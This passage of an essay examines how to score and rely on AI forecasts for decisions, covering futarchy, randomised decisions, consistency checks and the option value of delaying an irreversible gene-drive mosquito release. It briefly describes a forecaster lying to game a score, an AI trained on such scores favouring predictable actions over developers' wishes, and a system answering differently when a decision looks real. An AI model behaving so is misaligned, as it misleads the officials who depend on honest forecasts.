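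Scoring is also harder, because half of the forecasts can never be checked against an outcome. This can reward dishonesty. Suppose an agency will fund whichever of two projects a forecaster rates higher. Project A has a 60% chance of success and project B has 10%. An honest forecaster leads the agency to choose A and expects a Brier score of 0.6 × 0.4 = 0.24. If the forecaster instead claims that A has only a 5% chance but gives an honest 10% for B, the agency chooses B and the expected score is 0.1 × 0.9 = 0.09. The lie lowers, and so improves, the expected score, and nobody can ever check it because A is not funded. *Joint Scoring Rules* (2024) warns that training an AI model with such a score would teach it to favour actions whose results are easy to predict over actions that its developers want.

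Honest conditional forecasts can mislead as well. Suppose a government may rescue its banks, and it is more likely to do so in a severe crisis:

| | Chance of this crisis | Chance of a rescue | Recession if rescued | Recession if not |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Severe crisis | 20% | 90% | 70% | 90% |
| Mild crisis | 80% | 10% | 10% | 20% |

A rescue makes a recession less likely in either kind of crisis. The chance of a recession would be 0.2 × 70% + 0.8 × 10% = 22% if the government rescued the banks however severe the crisis was, and 34% if it never rescued them. But a forecaster asked for the chance of a recession *given that* a rescue happens should answer 52%, because a rescue probably means that the crisis is severe. Given no rescue, the forecaster should answer 22%. Both answers are correct, but a government that compared them would wrongly conclude that rescues cause recessions.

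Statisticians write P(recession | rescue) for the probability of a recession once we learn of a rescue, and P(recession | do(rescue)) for the probability of a recession if we order one.

Some economists and bloggers have proposed making decisions with pairs of prediction markets, an idea called futarchy. Traders in one market might bet on whether there will be a recession if the government rescues the banks, and traders in the other on whether there will be one if it doesn't. Traders get their money back in the market whose condition isn't met. Dynomight argues in *Futarchy's fundamental flaw* that such markets estimate how likely an outcome is given each decision, when the decision-maker needs to know how the decision itself would change that likelihood.

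The problem remains when the prices make the decision. In Dynomight's example, the market will choose one of two coins to flip, and a contract on the chosen coin pays $1 if it lands heads. Coin A lands heads 60% of the time. Coin B always lands the same way, which has a 59% chance of being heads. Coin A is the better choice, but traders should pay more for B if they expect to learn which way it lands before the market closes. If B always lands tails, its price will collapse, nobody will flip it, and traders will get a refund on their B contracts. When Bolton Bailey ran this as a real market, traders bid B far above A.

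In *Futarchy's Minor Flaw*, the economist Robin Hanson replies that the prices are biased only when new information arrives between the trading and the decision. In Bailey's market, the prices were right by the close, after everyone had learned what coin B was. Hanson recommends announcing the time of a decision just before it is made, and letting people with inside information trade. In the banking example, if traders knew the crisis was severe, they would compare 70% with 90% and favour a rescue.

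Hanson's remedy should work when the decision-makers know nothing important that the traders don't. A government with secret intelligence about a rival is unlikely to meet this condition, and officials who traded on that intelligence would reveal it.

AI forecasters offer another way round the problem, because they can answer many more questions than people can. Someone could ask for the chance of a recession with and without a rescue in each kind of crisis, then average the answers, weighted by the chance of each crisis, which gives the correct 22% and 34%. Ten yes-or-no background conditions would produce 1,024 combinations, which is impractical for people but practical for AI. Alexander knows of at least one company that tries something similar, but knows of no studies of how well it works. The method can only correct for conditions someone has thought to include.

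### Choosing at random

A more reliable remedy is to make some decisions at random. If the agency usually follows the forecast but chooses the lower-rated project 1% of the time, every forecast has some chance of being checked against an outcome. The agency then divides each score by the probability that it would choose that project, so the score for a project with a 1% chance of selection is multiplied by 100. On average, this is the same as scoring both forecasts every time. The honest forecaster's expected total is 0.24 + 0.09 = 0.33. Claiming 5% for project A raises it to 0.63, so the forecaster no longer gains by lying.

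Random choice also separates cause from correlation, as it does in a randomised medical trial. If a government used a lottery to decide whether to rescue certain banks, it could compare the banks chosen for rescue with those the lottery ruled out.

The drawback is that the decision-maker must sometimes take an action that looks worse. Wang and Pfeiffer (2023) point out in *Proxy Forecasting to Avoid Stochastic Decision Rules in Decision Markets* that the less often this happens, the more the rewards vary and the larger the worst-case losses become. In the example, an honest forecaster who gives project B a 10% chance would get a penalty of 81 if the agency happened to choose B and it succeeded.

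An agency that funds hundreds of small projects can accept these drawbacks, but a government facing a single enormous decision can't. If the worse option would do $1 trillion more damage, a 1% chance of choosing it adds $10 billion in expected damage. If the lottery selected that option, the government would probably refuse to carry it out, and forecasters who expected the refusal would have no reason to forecast that option's effects honestly. Even if the government kept its word, it would see only one outcome of one choice, which is far too little to estimate the effect or judge the forecaster.

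*Joint Scoring Rules* proves that when two or more forecasters compete for a fixed total score, the decision-maker can get honest forecasts while randomising only among actions it would be willing to take. The decision-maker therefore doesn't have to risk a disastrous option, but each decision still produces only one outcome to score the forecasts against.

Researchers can observe both paths in a simulation. The Forecasting Research Institute is testing AI forecasters on *Freeciv*, a strategy game, because a researcher can reload a saved game, change one decision and play it again many times. These replays could show whether a system confuses conditional forecasts with causal ones, but not whether it understands real governments.

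### Checking forecasts without an outcome

When the outcome won't be known in time, researchers can still check whether a forecaster's answers are consistent with each other. Someone who thinks the risk of nuclear war is 1% every year, independently of other years, should put the risk over a century at 1 − 0.99¹⁰⁰, or 63.4%. Saying 1% or 100% would be a mistake whatever happens. If a forecaster gives a 10% chance of war within 10 years and 8% within 25, at least one figure must be wrong by a percentage point or more, because the longer period includes the shorter one.

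Tetlock and colleagues found that forecasters mostly raised their estimates too little as the forecast period got longer. The proliferation specialists came closest to the correct arithmetic and were also the most accurate. This suggests that consistency is a useful sign of accuracy, though the study had few specialists.

Consistency checks take little effort and can be done before the outcomes are known. They can catch careless reasoning, but not a consistent mistake. A forecaster who put the yearly risk of war at 0.1% when it was really 1% would pass by giving 9.5% for the century. The misleading pair of forecasts about bank rescues would also pass, because 52% and 22%, weighted by the chances of a rescue and of no rescue, average to the correct overall chance of a recession, about 30%.

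Another substitute is to score forecasters by how well they predict the answers of other well-informed people. In one of Wang and Pfeiffer's schemes, the decision-maker has some private evidence about an action, and forecasters try to predict that evidence instead of the action's outcome. The score doesn't depend on which action the decision-maker takes, so the decision-maker doesn't need to choose at random. If the decision-maker has no evidence, forecasters can predict another forecaster's report instead.

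Forecasters could then agree without doing any work, for instance by always saying "low risk". The usual safeguard is to compare how often two forecasters agree on the same question with how often their answers to unrelated questions match. Suppose success and failure are equally likely, and two forecasters have independent evidence that is right two-thirds of the time. They will agree on the same question 56% of the time and match on unrelated ones 50% of the time. Two forecasters who always say "low risk" match 100% of the time in both cases, so they get no credit.

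This can catch laziness and random error, but it rewards errors that everyone shares. In 2022, scoring people by their agreement with superforecasters would have favoured those who gave AI a 2% chance of Olympiad gold over those who gave it 9%. FutureSearch and Preseen may likewise have given similar answers about the treaty because their underlying models are similar, not because they had independent evidence.

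Near-term indicators allow part of a long-range forecast to be tested against real outcomes. From 2022 to 2023, the Forecasting Research Institute experimented with conditional trees, which link a distant risk to earlier events that would change people's estimates of it. Suppose a forecaster puts the risk of an AI catastrophe at 10% and names a warning sign with a 30% chance of appearing by 2030. If it appears, the forecaster will raise the estimate to 24%, and if not, lower it to 4%. Weighted by the chance of each outcome, these estimates average 10%, as they must to be consistent with the original forecast. By 2030, others can check whether the sign appeared and whether the forecaster changed the estimate as promised, but not whether 24% and 4% were the right numbers, because those are also long-range conditional forecasts.

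An indicator also helps only if people disagree about how it will turn out, and one outcome may be much more informative than the other. One of the persuasion tournament's questions is whether the philosopher Nick Bostrom will affirm by 2030 that artificial general intelligence exists. Superforecasters gave this a 1% chance and experts 9%. The result will favour the experts by nine to one if he does, but the superforecasters by only 99 to 91 if he doesn't, so in that case hardly anyone should change their mind.

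## Relying on a forecast for a decision that cannot be undone

Malaria killed about 610,000 people in 2024, according to WHO's *World malaria report 2025*. Biologists are developing mosquitoes whose altered genes could spread through the wild population and prevent many such deaths, but it may be impossible to remove those genes afterwards. If an AI forecast that a release would very likely succeed, a health minister would have to choose between releasing the mosquitoes, which might be irreversible, and waiting while more people die.

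### A gene that spreads itself

An animal normally passes a given copy of a gene to half its offspring. A gene drive raises that share, so a chosen trait can spread even if it doesn't help the animals survive. Think Global Health's *As Malaria Spreads, Africa Needs Data on Gene-Edited Mosquitos* explains that developers want either to collapse mosquito populations or to leave mosquitoes alive but unable to transmit malaria.

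A simplified calculation shows how quickly a release could become irreversible. Suppose carriers pass the drive to all their offspring and survive as well as other mosquitoes. If a share q of the population's gene copies contain the drive, a mosquito in the next generation has a (1 − q)² chance of inheriting it from neither parent. The share therefore grows to 1 − (1 − q)². A drive that starts at 1% reaches 47% after six generations and over 99% after nine. Real drives would spread less efficiently, but monitors who noticed a problem in the sixth generation might well be too late to reverse the release.

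This persistence is also much of the appeal, because a successful drive would keep working without new money. Governments have to pay for bed nets and spraying repeatedly, and in 2024 they and their donors had $3.9 billion for malaria work against a target of $9.3 billion.

Nobody has yet released gene-drive mosquitoes in Africa. Modest releases in cages and large indoor enclosures have wiped out much of the population inside. *Gene-drive-capable mosquitoes suppress patient-derived malaria* describes a strain engineered in Tanzania that strongly inhibited parasites taken from infected children. That strain has only part of a gene drive, so the trait spreads preferentially only when a second strain supplies Cas9, an enzyme that cuts DNA.

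### The value of keeping options open

Two economics papers from 1974 explain why an irreversible choice needs a stronger case than a reversible one. Arrow and Fisher (1974), in *Environmental Preservation, Uncertainty, and Irreversibility*, asked when a society should permanently develop a natural area. According to Sunstein (2008), in *Two Conceptions of Irreversible Environmental Harm*, their example was a redwood forest that the authorities could preserve or open to logging. Henry (1974), in *Investment decisions under uncertainty*, considered a ring road around Paris that would destroy public forests.

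If the authorities keep an ancient forest, they can still fell it later, but once they fell it they can't restore it. If they expect to learn more about what the forest is worth, keeping it has an extra benefit, because they can still act on what they learn. A calculation that replaces the uncertain future with its average leaves this benefit out, so it favours the irreversible choice too often, even for someone who doesn't mind risk.

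Fisher (1997), in *Investment Under Uncertainty and Option Value in Environmental Economics*, expresses the benefit as the difference between two averages. If going ahead has an uncertain net payoff X and not going ahead has a payoff of 0, the formula reduces to

option value = E[max(X, 0)] − max(E[X], 0).

The first term is the average result for someone who learns X before choosing, and the second is the result for someone who must choose on the average alone. The difference is never negative, because a person who learns X can ignore it and make the same choice they would have made without it.

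Suppose, with invented numbers, that releasing the mosquitoes is worth +10 if a forecast of success is right and −100 if it is wrong. An AI system puts the chance of success at 95%. The expected value of a release is

0.95 × 10 − 0.05 × 100 = 4.5,

so releasing looks better than doing nothing. If the system is overconfident and such forecasts come true only 88% of the time, the expected value is −3.2. The break-even probability is 100/110, or 90.9%.

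Now suppose that the system is perfectly calibrated, and that a trial would reveal the truth at a cost of 1, which represents the harm malaria does in the meantime. The minister would release the mosquitoes only if the trial showed that the forecast was right. The expected value of waiting is

0.95 × 10 + 0.05 × 0 − 1 = 8.5.

Waiting is clearly the better choice, because even a calibrated 95% forecast is wrong one time in 20, and the trial would let the minister avoid the loss then. If waiting lowers the payoff by 1, the probability of success would have to exceed 99%, not 90.9%, to justify an immediate release.

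The option value in this example is 9.5 − 4.5 = 5. Once waiting costs more than that, the minister should act:

| Cost of waiting | Release now | Wait for the trial |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 4.5 | 8.5 |
| 5 | 4.5 | 4.5 |
| 7 | 4.5 | 2.5 |

Real trials give imperfect information. If this trial would expose a harmful drive only 80% of the time, its value before costs falls from 5 to 4. If it would also wrongly reject one good drive in ten, its value falls to about 3. OECD's *Quasi-option value* points out that waiting has no option value if the minister would learn nothing from it. Officials who want to delay should therefore be able to say what they expect to learn and when.

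The 1974 result holds for all-or-nothing choices, and a self-spreading release is close to one. Economists have disputed whether it also holds when people can choose how much to invest and the benefits don't rise in proportion to the investment. Narain, Hanemann and Fisher (2002), in *Uncertainty, Learning, and the Irreversibility Effect*, argue that it usually does and that the real exceptions are probably unimportant in practice. Leaving out option value may still matter less than other errors in the calculation. The OECD describes a study of Costa Rican forests in which option value mattered considerably less than valuing the forests correctly.

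### When waiting is irreversible too

A child's death from malaria during a trial is also an irreversible loss. Sunstein argues that irreversible losses often lie on both sides of a decision, and that waiting to learn more makes sense only if little is lost in the meantime. Suppose a gene drive would prevent a tenth of Africa's malaria deaths, a share invented for illustration. Africa has about 95% of the world's malaria burden, so at the 2024 death toll, each year of delay would mean about 58,000 deaths that the drive would have prevented.

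Delay may also become more harmful over time. According to WHO's *World Malaria Day 2026* (2026), 48 of 53 reporting countries have confirmed resistance to pyrethroids, the main insecticides on bed nets. Opportunities can also disappear. *Adding important nuances to "preserve option value" arguments* suggests asking how much of the benefit a similar action could still achieve later, and at what risk. For a gene drive, the answer depends on whether the funding, trained staff and public consent would still be there in five years.

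*Mosquitoes are a choice* (Rosen, 2026) argues that the technology to eradicate mosquito-borne disease already exists and that people need the courage to use it. Nobody has tried this technology in the wild, so courage is a poor basis for deciding to use it, but Rosen's impatience usefully challenges the habit of treating delay as the safe choice. Think Global Health similarly complains that campaigners describe the risks of gene drives vividly but barely mention the risks of doing nothing.

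### From a good record to a justified release

Someone who wants to release the mosquitoes on the strength of an AI forecast needs five premises:

1. The forecaster has a good track record.
2. The question about the release belongs to the class of questions in that record.
3. The same system is answering, and it has no reason to answer differently.
4. The forecast concerns the effect of releasing the mosquitoes.
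5. The remaining chance of error is tolerable.

A good record can still be too short for this decision. Suppose a system has made 100 independent forecasts, each with 95% probability, and 95 of them came true. The true rate could plausibly be anywhere from 89% to 98%, which includes rates below the break-even point of 90.9%. If 285 of 300 came true, the plausible range would start at about 92%, just above break-even. A public record of that size, with the failures included, would be enough to answer the objection for the invented payoffs. A larger possible loss would require a much longer record.

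No forecast about a wild gene-drive release has been scored against an outcome, because there has been no release. The question could count as one about malaria, ecology or new technologies, and the system may have a different track record in each. Cage experiments help, but a cage has no seasons or migrating insects. Think Global Health notes that several mosquito species transmit malaria in Africa, so a drive that works very well against one might have limited impact where others transmit most of the disease. The best available evidence would be prospective forecasts about the steps before a release, such as how far modified males travel and how long they survive. If the system predicted those accurately at several different sites, officials would have some reason to trust it at the next one. They would still have little evidence about what happens after a drive has spread across a region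 for ten years.

The system that makes the forecast may differ from the one that was tested. Its developer may have updated it since, or a sponsor may have asked six systems and reported the most encouraging answer. The system might also answer differently when there are signs that the decision is real, and a good test record can't rule this out. An independent body could deal with much of this by freezing the version, fixing the wording of the question, repeating it with different apparent stakes and publishing every answer. Think Global Health calls for a similar separation for the mosquitoes, in which their developers would supply the strains and safety data but would not judge whether the technology is ready.

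A forecast that malaria will fall after a release may be accurate even if the drive does nothing, for instance if governments release the mosquitoes first in districts where clinics are already improving. As with the bank rescues, the minister needs to know what the release itself would change. Choosing the release sites by lottery would normally help to test forecasts of that effect. But the drive may spread beyond the chosen sites, so the comparison areas have to be far apart or isolated, and there may be few of them. Researchers could get a larger sample by first testing forecasts about modified mosquitoes without a self-spreading drive.

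Whether the remaining error is tolerable depends on how bad a failure would be, and the −100 in the example is a guess. If the loss were 1,000, the break-even probability would rise to 99%. If researchers had a proven way to halt the drive and could limit the loss to 20, it would drop to 67%. Evidence about how to recover from a mistake may therefore do more to justify a release than a better forecast would. Some losses are also hard to express as a number. Sunstein argues that people who object to the extinction of a species often mean that the loss is both large and different in kind from a loss of money.

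Small doubts about several premises add up. If the minister is 95% sure of each of the first four premises, and the doubts are unrelated, the chance that all four hold is 81%. If the forecast has a 95% chance of being right when they all hold and a 60% chance otherwise, its overall chance of being right is about 88.5%. These numbers are also invented, but they show how a forecast of 95% can fall below the break-even point even if no one finds a serious fault in it.

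### The case for relying on the forecast anyway

A minister who rejects the AI forecast still has to decide, and will probably turn to a panel of experts. Relying on the panel's forecast would require the same five premises to hold. Its members have never seen a gene drive released in Africa either. Few experts keep a scored record of their forecasts, and some have careers or funding that depend on the answer. In the 2022 persuasion tournament, individual experts and superforecasters were no more accurate than a rule that predicted no change. On short-range questions, teams of AI systems now score about as well as teams of professional forecasters.

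It would therefore be a mistake to demand near-certainty from the AI while accepting an unscored opinion from the panel. If the AI had the better record on the steps leading up to a release, ignoring it would lead to worse decisions and more deaths. The argument is strongest for the many small decisions in a malaria programme, where a record builds up quickly. It is weaker for the release itself, because the AI and the panel may both be guessing about it.

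### Consent and shared mistakes

Even with a perfect forecast, the minister would still have to decide how to weigh the possible outcomes. Suppose a country with a heavy malaria burden values success at 10 and failure at −100, while its neighbour, with little malaria, values them at 10 and −300. To approve the release, the first country needs a 90.9% chance of success and the second needs 96.8%. Both can accept a forecast of 95% and still disagree about the release. Mosquitoes cross borders, so the first country can't act on its own values without imposing the result on the second.

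A project in Burkina Faso shows that expert approval may not be enough even within one country. Target Malaria (2025), a research consortium, reports that in July 2025 the national biosafety and environmental agencies approved a small release of genetically modified mosquitoes that had no gene drive. An ethics committee and the local communities also agreed. The team released the mosquitoes on August 11. The authorities told it to suspend its work on August 18, and a ministry announced on August 22 that it had terminated the whole project.

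A better forecast of how the mosquitoes would behave might not have changed this, since the official reviews were already favourable. Think Global Health concludes that going ahead responsibly requires national sovereignty, transparency and public legitimacy. An AI forecast of whether the public will accept a release might be useful, but it does not replace asking them.

Burkina Faso's government could still reverse its decision after the male mosquitoes were released. According to *Mosquito gene drive cancellation disrupts Africa's malaria research* (Nakkazi, 2025), the authorities sealed the facilities, ordered all samples destroyed, and treated the village with insecticide to neutralise the released males. The government might not have had that option if a gene drive had become established.

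Widespread reliance on similar AI systems would create another danger. If three neighbouring countries must all approve a release but their advisers use the same model, the three approvals may provide little more assurance than one, because the advisers will tend to miss the same flaws.

Deferring to the AI may also erode the skills of the people who are supposed to catch such errors. An ecologist who always starts from the AI's answer gets little practice at forecasting and little feedback on their own judgment. After some years, the ministry's review panel might have nobody who could recognise a bad forecast. An easy precaution is to have the experts write down their own probabilities before they see the AI's, and to score both. This keeps the experts in practice and lets the ministry see when their judgment adds something to the AI's forecast.

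### Four rules for reliance

A government can give a forecast more or less authority over what happens. The records in this table are inferences from the evidence on forecasting and from the invented payoffs, not official standards:

| Rule | What the forecast may decide | Record it would need (inferred) |
|---|---|---|
| Advice only | Nothing by itself | Better scores than a simple baseline on related questions |
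| Reliance for reversible steps | Where to survey, or where to test mosquitoes without a drive | Calibration on a few hundred recent questions of the same kind |
| Staged release with stopping points | Whether to recommend the next stage | Accurate forecasts, fixed in advance, of the earlier stages at several different sites |
| Agreement of independent methods | Whether an irreversible step may go ahead | A separate record for each method, and evidence that they rarely fail on the same cases |

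Treating the forecast only as advice requires the least evidence, but it may restrain officials less than it seems to. A busy minister can follow the advice every time while remaining formally in charge. This rule works better if officials must record their own reasons for a decision, even when they agree with the AI.

Relying on a forecast for reversible steps has the best balance of risk and benefit. If an error does 10 units of harm instead of 100, and success still brings 10 units of benefit, the break-even probability is only 50%. Errors also show up within months and add to the track record. The danger is that a series of small steps can build up staff, money and expectations until the irreversible step seems inevitable. A government can reduce that danger by requiring different people to make a fresh decision before anyone releases a self-spreading gene drive.

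Staged release partly suits this technology. A study of genetically modified mosquitoes in Djibouti has begun to take this approach, and its findings will help inform larger studies, according to LSHTM's *New study to evaluate genetically modified mosquitoes for malaria control in Djibouti*. Think Global Health wants the rules for monitoring and stopping a trial to be transparent from the start. Forecasts could be part of those rules. For example, the AI might predict that nearly all released males will stay within two kilometres, and the trial would stop if more than a few travelled five (both distances are invented). A wrong prediction would also count against relying on the system at the next stage, even if the mosquitoes did no harm.

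But a stopping point is of little use once a drive can sustain itself, because the drive can keep spreading after officials stop releasing mosquitoes. The partial drive from Tanzania suggests a possible intermediate stage, in which researchers study the malaria-blocking trait without the Cas9 that makes it spread. Eventually, though, the next stage is irreversible, and the earlier stages provide only indirect evidence about it.

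For that step, the government could require agreement between methods that are likely to make different mistakes, such as an AI forecast, a population-genetics simulation, and the judgment of field ecologists who haven't seen the other two. Their agreement means little if the AI has learned mostly from the simulation's published results or if the ecologists used the same AI. Requiring agreement also blocks more good gene drives. If three independent methods each wrongly reject 10% of good drives, the requirement will block about 27% of them.

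The most defensible policy is probably to rely on well-tested forecasts for reversible steps and to treat them only as advice when deciding on the self-spreading release. That release would also need successful earlier stages, agreement between independent methods and the consent of the countries the mosquitoes could reach. A government could use this demanding standard as an excuse never to decide, so officials should state at the outset which results would lead them to release the mosquitoes and when they will decide. If each year of waiting adds a loss of 1 in the worked example, even a perfect trial justifies a delay of at most five years, and the imperfect one about three.
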